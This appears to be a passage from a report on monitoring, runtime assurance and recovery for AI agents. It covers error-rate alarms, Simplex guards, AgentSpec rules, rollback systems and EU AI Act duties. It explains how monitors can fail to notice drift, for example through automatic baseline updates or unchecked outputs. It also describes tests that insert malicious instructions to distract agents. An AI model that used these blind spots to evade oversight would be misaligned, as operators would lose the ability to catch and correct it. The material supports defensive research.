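To detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%, the monitor keeps a running score. Each error adds ln(0.04/0.02), or 0.693, and each correct decision adds ln(0.96/0.98), or −0.0206. The score usually drifts down to zero and stays near it, but it climbs if errors become more common. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold, here 5.

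| | Test for a rise to 4% | Test for a rise to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Change in score after an error | +0.693 | +1.609 |
| Change in score after a correct decision | −0.0206 | −0.0852 |
| Average change per decision at the raised rate | +0.0079 | +0.0843 |
| Decisions needed to notice the rise | about 630 | about 60 |
| Decisions between false alarms at the normal rate | about 30,000 | about 5,000 |

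The detection times come from dividing 5 by the average change in the score per decision. They are slightly too long because the score can't fall below zero. The larger rise is much easier to detect, since each error is stronger evidence for it and errors arrive more often.

If the agent handles 1,000 claims a day, the 4% test will detect a doubled error rate within a day and give a false alarm about once a month. Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 would make false alarms roughly seven times less frequent but delay detection by about 250 decisions.

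All of this assumes that the monitor is told whether each decision was right. The test needs 630 checked claims, so if staff check only one claim in 20, the agent will have processed 12,600 claims by then and, at a 4% error rate, made about 500 mistakes. The checks must also be accurate. If reviewers checked the regulatory assistant's summaries only against its outdated document store, the score would stay at zero.

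### False alarms and legitimate change

An alarm is evidence that the error rate has changed, but it does not identify the cause. After an airline strike, a travel agent's customers may send harder requests, which would raise the error rate even though the agent has not changed. The operator may still want to know about the increase, but reverting to last month's version of the agent would not help. Bhardwaj's composite drift score does not identify the cause of a change either.

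Running the agent regularly on a fixed set of tasks can help show whether a deviation comes from a change in the agent or in the requests it receives. If its results on these tasks are unchanged, the requests have probably changed. But this comparison can mislead if the tasks no longer reflect current rules or prices.

When a change is legitimate, the operator has to update the baseline, but automatic updates can hide a gradual rise in errors. If the error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points each month and the software recalculates the baseline every month, the rate can double from 2% to 4% in 20 months without any month looking unusual. Comparing each month's rate with the original baseline as well would reveal the increase.

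False alarms also add up across monitors. Twenty independent monitors that each raise one false alarm a month together produce about two every three days, and staff may stop investigating alarms.

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes a system that monitors several kinds of behaviour and corrects for the number of comparisons. It also looks for suspicious sequences, such as five consecutive transfers of $4,800 to the same account, that would each seem normal alone. Its automatic controls can tighten the agent's limits or stop it, but never loosen the limits. This makes it harder for an attacker to manipulate the system into loosening them, but each false alarm could leave the agent more restricted until a person intervenes. The paper gives no measured results for the proposal.

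### Runtime assurance in aircraft and robots

If one wrong decision can crash an aircraft, engineers cannot wait for sixty decisions. They need a monitor that can intervene before the first failure.

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona during a hard turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled it level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the terrain. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce runtime assurance, in which a monitor overrides a pilot or an unverified controller when necessary to keep a system safe.

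In the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller normally operates the system while a monitor checks the system's state. If the system nears a state from which it could no longer be kept safe, the monitor switches to a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. The safety proof does not depend on how the advanced controller works, so engineers can replace that controller without repeating the proof. Safety therefore relies much less on test results, which lose value with each update.

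The difficult part is deciding when to switch to the backup controller. The monitor has to switch while the backup can still prevent a violation, so checking only whether a condition such as "do not hit the wall" has been broken is not enough. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not yet hit it but can no longer avoid doing so.

A monitor can use a simple rule to decide when a delivery robot must start braking in a straight line, because the robot needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, where v is its speed and a is its braking deceleration. With a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2 metres at 2 metres per second and 8 metres at twice that speed. If a wet surface halves the deceleration, it needs 4 metres at the original speed, so a monitor that assumes dry ground would start braking too late. The monitor also has to allow for the distance the robot covers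 between checks.

For more complicated machines, engineers can calculate the recoverable region in advance or have the monitor simulate the backup manoeuvre during operation. Advance calculation leaves little work for the onboard computer, but it can often cover only a region much smaller than the true one, so the backup takes over unnecessarily. Simulation handles more complex machines, but longer predictions are more sensitive to noise and model errors. The simulated manoeuvre must also end where the system can stay safe, such as at a standstill for a ground robot or in a holding circle for a plane. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the description of the recoverable region limits how well any switching rule can work.

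The monitor also needs a rule for when to hand control back. If it does so as soon as the system is safe again, control may switch rapidly between the two controllers, causing jerky movement and wear. Auto GCAS instead continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

Unnecessary interventions can defeat the purpose of an automatic safety system. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers of Auto GCAS, an automatic ground collision avoidance system for aircraft, ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, designers chose to treat an intervention as a nuisance if at least 1.5 seconds remained for a successful recovery.

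Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, favour such guards for AI more generally because they doubt that anyone can understand a learned component well enough to assure it directly. They acknowledge that a guard on a self-driving car may itself need AI to recognise other vehicles. If the guard and the driving system both fail to detect a pedestrian, even a perfect braking rule will not help.

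### Rule enforcement with AgentSpec

Safeguards for an office agent usually work through rules about its actions, since it has no equivalent of a vehicle's braking distance. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for such rules. Each rule names a triggering event, the conditions to check and what to do if they hold. For example, before any bank transfer, the software can check whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, ask the user to approve the transfer. A rule can instead stop the agent, carry out a preset action or have the model reconsider.

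The AgentSpec evaluation covered agents that write code, control household robots and drive simulated cars. It used rules written by hand from descriptions of the risks.

In the coding test, the agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). The paper's headline figure of over 90% matches these counts only if one leaves out two categories in which the researchers found that the programs lacked the intended flaw. The researchers also judged 58 of the flagged programs, about one in six, to be harmless and let them run.

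The household agent carried out none of the hazardous instructions with AgentSpec, compared with up to 79% without it, depending on the category. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a drop of about one in 13. The simulated cars obeyed the law in all eight scenarios. Checking a rule's conditions took under three milliseconds on average, while the agents' runs lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

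These results are good for known hazards but provide less evidence about new ones, because the rules covered the same kinds of risk as the tests. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model were weaker, catching 87% of the risky code and preventing violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. One of o1's household rules banned all pouring, which would also stop a robot from watering a plant.

The paper describes the 95.56% figure for o1's household rules in two incompatible ways. In one place it is the share of risky cases the rules stopped, and in another it is their precision, the share of flagged cases that were really risky. Precision makes more sense, because the paper also reports that the rules' recall, the share of risky cases they caught, was 70.96%. On that reading, the rules missed about 29% of risky cases.

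Stopping a software agent is a less reliable fallback than stopping a robot. If a rule halts an agent after it has moved half of a company's files, the files are left split between two places. AgentSpec lets a designer specify a corrective action, but unlike a verified Simplex controller, it does not guarantee that safe recovery will still be possible.

### What agents did about errors in 95 failed runs

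Detecting a problem helps only if the response removes its cause. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that evidence against the error was available in 72% of them, but an agent, tool or checking program flagged a deviation in only 29 (31%). The agent that made the error or its orchestrator raised the flag in 17 of these runs, a tool or verifier in nine, and another agent in three. In 14 more runs, an agent only expressed doubt, for instance by writing "please verify", and nobody acted on it.

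Agents responded in 34 runs, mostly by making a new plan or trying again. None of these responses fully removed the wrong state, and only four removed part of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind the error, so an agent stuck in a loop soon entered another version of the same loop.

That result is less bad than it sounds, because Wang and colleagues selected failed runs and traced each failure to the earliest error whose consequences led to it. An error that an agent had fully repaired would rarely qualify, though they do mention genuine errors that agents repaired before a different one caused the failure. The study therefore helps show how repairs fail, but it can't show how often they succeed.

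They also considered which controls could have addressed the errors. A separate judge that read the unused evidence might have helped in 74% of runs, and checking beliefs against the environment might have helped in 43%. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated the mistake.

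These figures also come from a language model's annotations. The figures for controls are judgements about what might have worked, since nobody re-ran the agents with the controls in place.

### Restoring an earlier state

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests software that saves an agent's context and workspace files before each decision. If the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier point, and the software restores both. The agent also receives a note about what it tried and why that failed, which might keep it from repeating a bad plan.

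The system was tested on 82 engineering tasks, each with several related requirements. The table gives GPT-5.4's success rate with the full system and with one part removed.

| Set-up | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring files | 43.9% |
| Without restoring context | 65.9% |
| Without notes on failed attempts | 51.2% |

Restoring the agent's context without also restoring the files was worse than not rolling back at all, because the agent's changes remain in the files but its context has no record of them.

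Rewinding can also preserve good work that a complete restart would discard. In one task, an agent repaired a software library and then ran a catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote files it was supposed to keep. AgentRewind returned to the point between the two steps, which kept the repair and recovered the files. An agent that started over 26 times lost its repairs each time and never met all the requirements.

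The gain depended on feedback from a program that, after each submission, identified the first requirement the agent had failed. Few operators have such a checker for everyday work. Recovery was also unreliable. From 50 states where ordinary runs had repeatedly failed, agents with AgentRewind completed the task in 30% of cases, compared with 8% for agents that simply continued.

### Actions that cannot be undone

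AgentRewind can restore files, but it can't recall a sent email or cancel a payment. If an agent pays a supplier and then returns to a point before the payment, its context no longer includes any record of the payment. Unless the agent's notes mention the payment, it may pay again.

*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) defines an operation as irreversible if the agent cannot restore the previous state with the information available at the time of recovery. Whether an action is reversible can therefore depend on record keeping. An agent that overwrites a customer's address can restore the old one if the software saved it, but otherwise it may have no way to find it.

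One system uses a small language model to work backwards from the point that an outside detector flags as the suspected start of drift. If the agent has only read data since then, the system rolls back the agent's message history. If the agent has changed anything, the system refers the case to a person, with a report on which changes look reversible, and does not try to reverse them itself.

El Hamraoui and colleagues tested recovery on 40 simulated office tasks after inserting a malicious instruction that distracted the agent with another task. An agent running on GPT-4o scored 35.3% without the distraction, 0% with it, and 27.5% when a trained recovery model was used after the distraction. When the malicious instruction remained in the environment, the system also had to warn the restarted agent about it. An agent running on the weaker GPT-4o mini then scored only 7.5%, compared with 20%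 in undisturbed runs. All these tests involved read-only drift, so they did not measure recovery after an agent has deleted or sent something.

Sometimes an agent doesn't know whether an action happened. For example, a payment request may time out after the bank has processed it. *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the software should keep such an action marked as unresolved and look for evidence before allowing another attempt. The paper distinguishes this from a condition that was once met but no longer holds. If a robot has opened a cabinet and someone closes it, the robot should open it again. But if its camera failed and it may already have put a cup inside, it should look before trying to place another.

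In simulated household tests, agents using this approach made all three necessary repairs and did not improperly repeat any action when evidence remained missing. The tests were small, but the distinction is just as relevant to office agents. An agent should check the account when a transfer may have gone through, but it only needs to log in again when a login has expired.

### Legal duties to monitor

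The European Union's AI Act requires some of this monitoring for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or to assess a person's creditworthiness. Under Article 15, these systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. Developers of systems that keep learning after sale must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, a form of the feedback problem discussed earlier.

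Under Article 72, the provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale. Organisations that use the system must monitor its operation according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider. Providers generally have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, and sooner in the most serious cases.

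The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Which dates apply depends on whether the postponement has become law.

Breaching these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher limit that Marín and Chaudhary cite, €35 million or 7%, applies to practices the Act bans outright. Many of the agents discussed in this report, such as one that stocks an office kitchen, would probably not count as high-risk.

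In the United States, NIST's voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends monitoring how AI systems behave in use and making people responsible for switching off a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. Like the EU Act, it sets no general figure for how large a change in performance should trigger an alarm.
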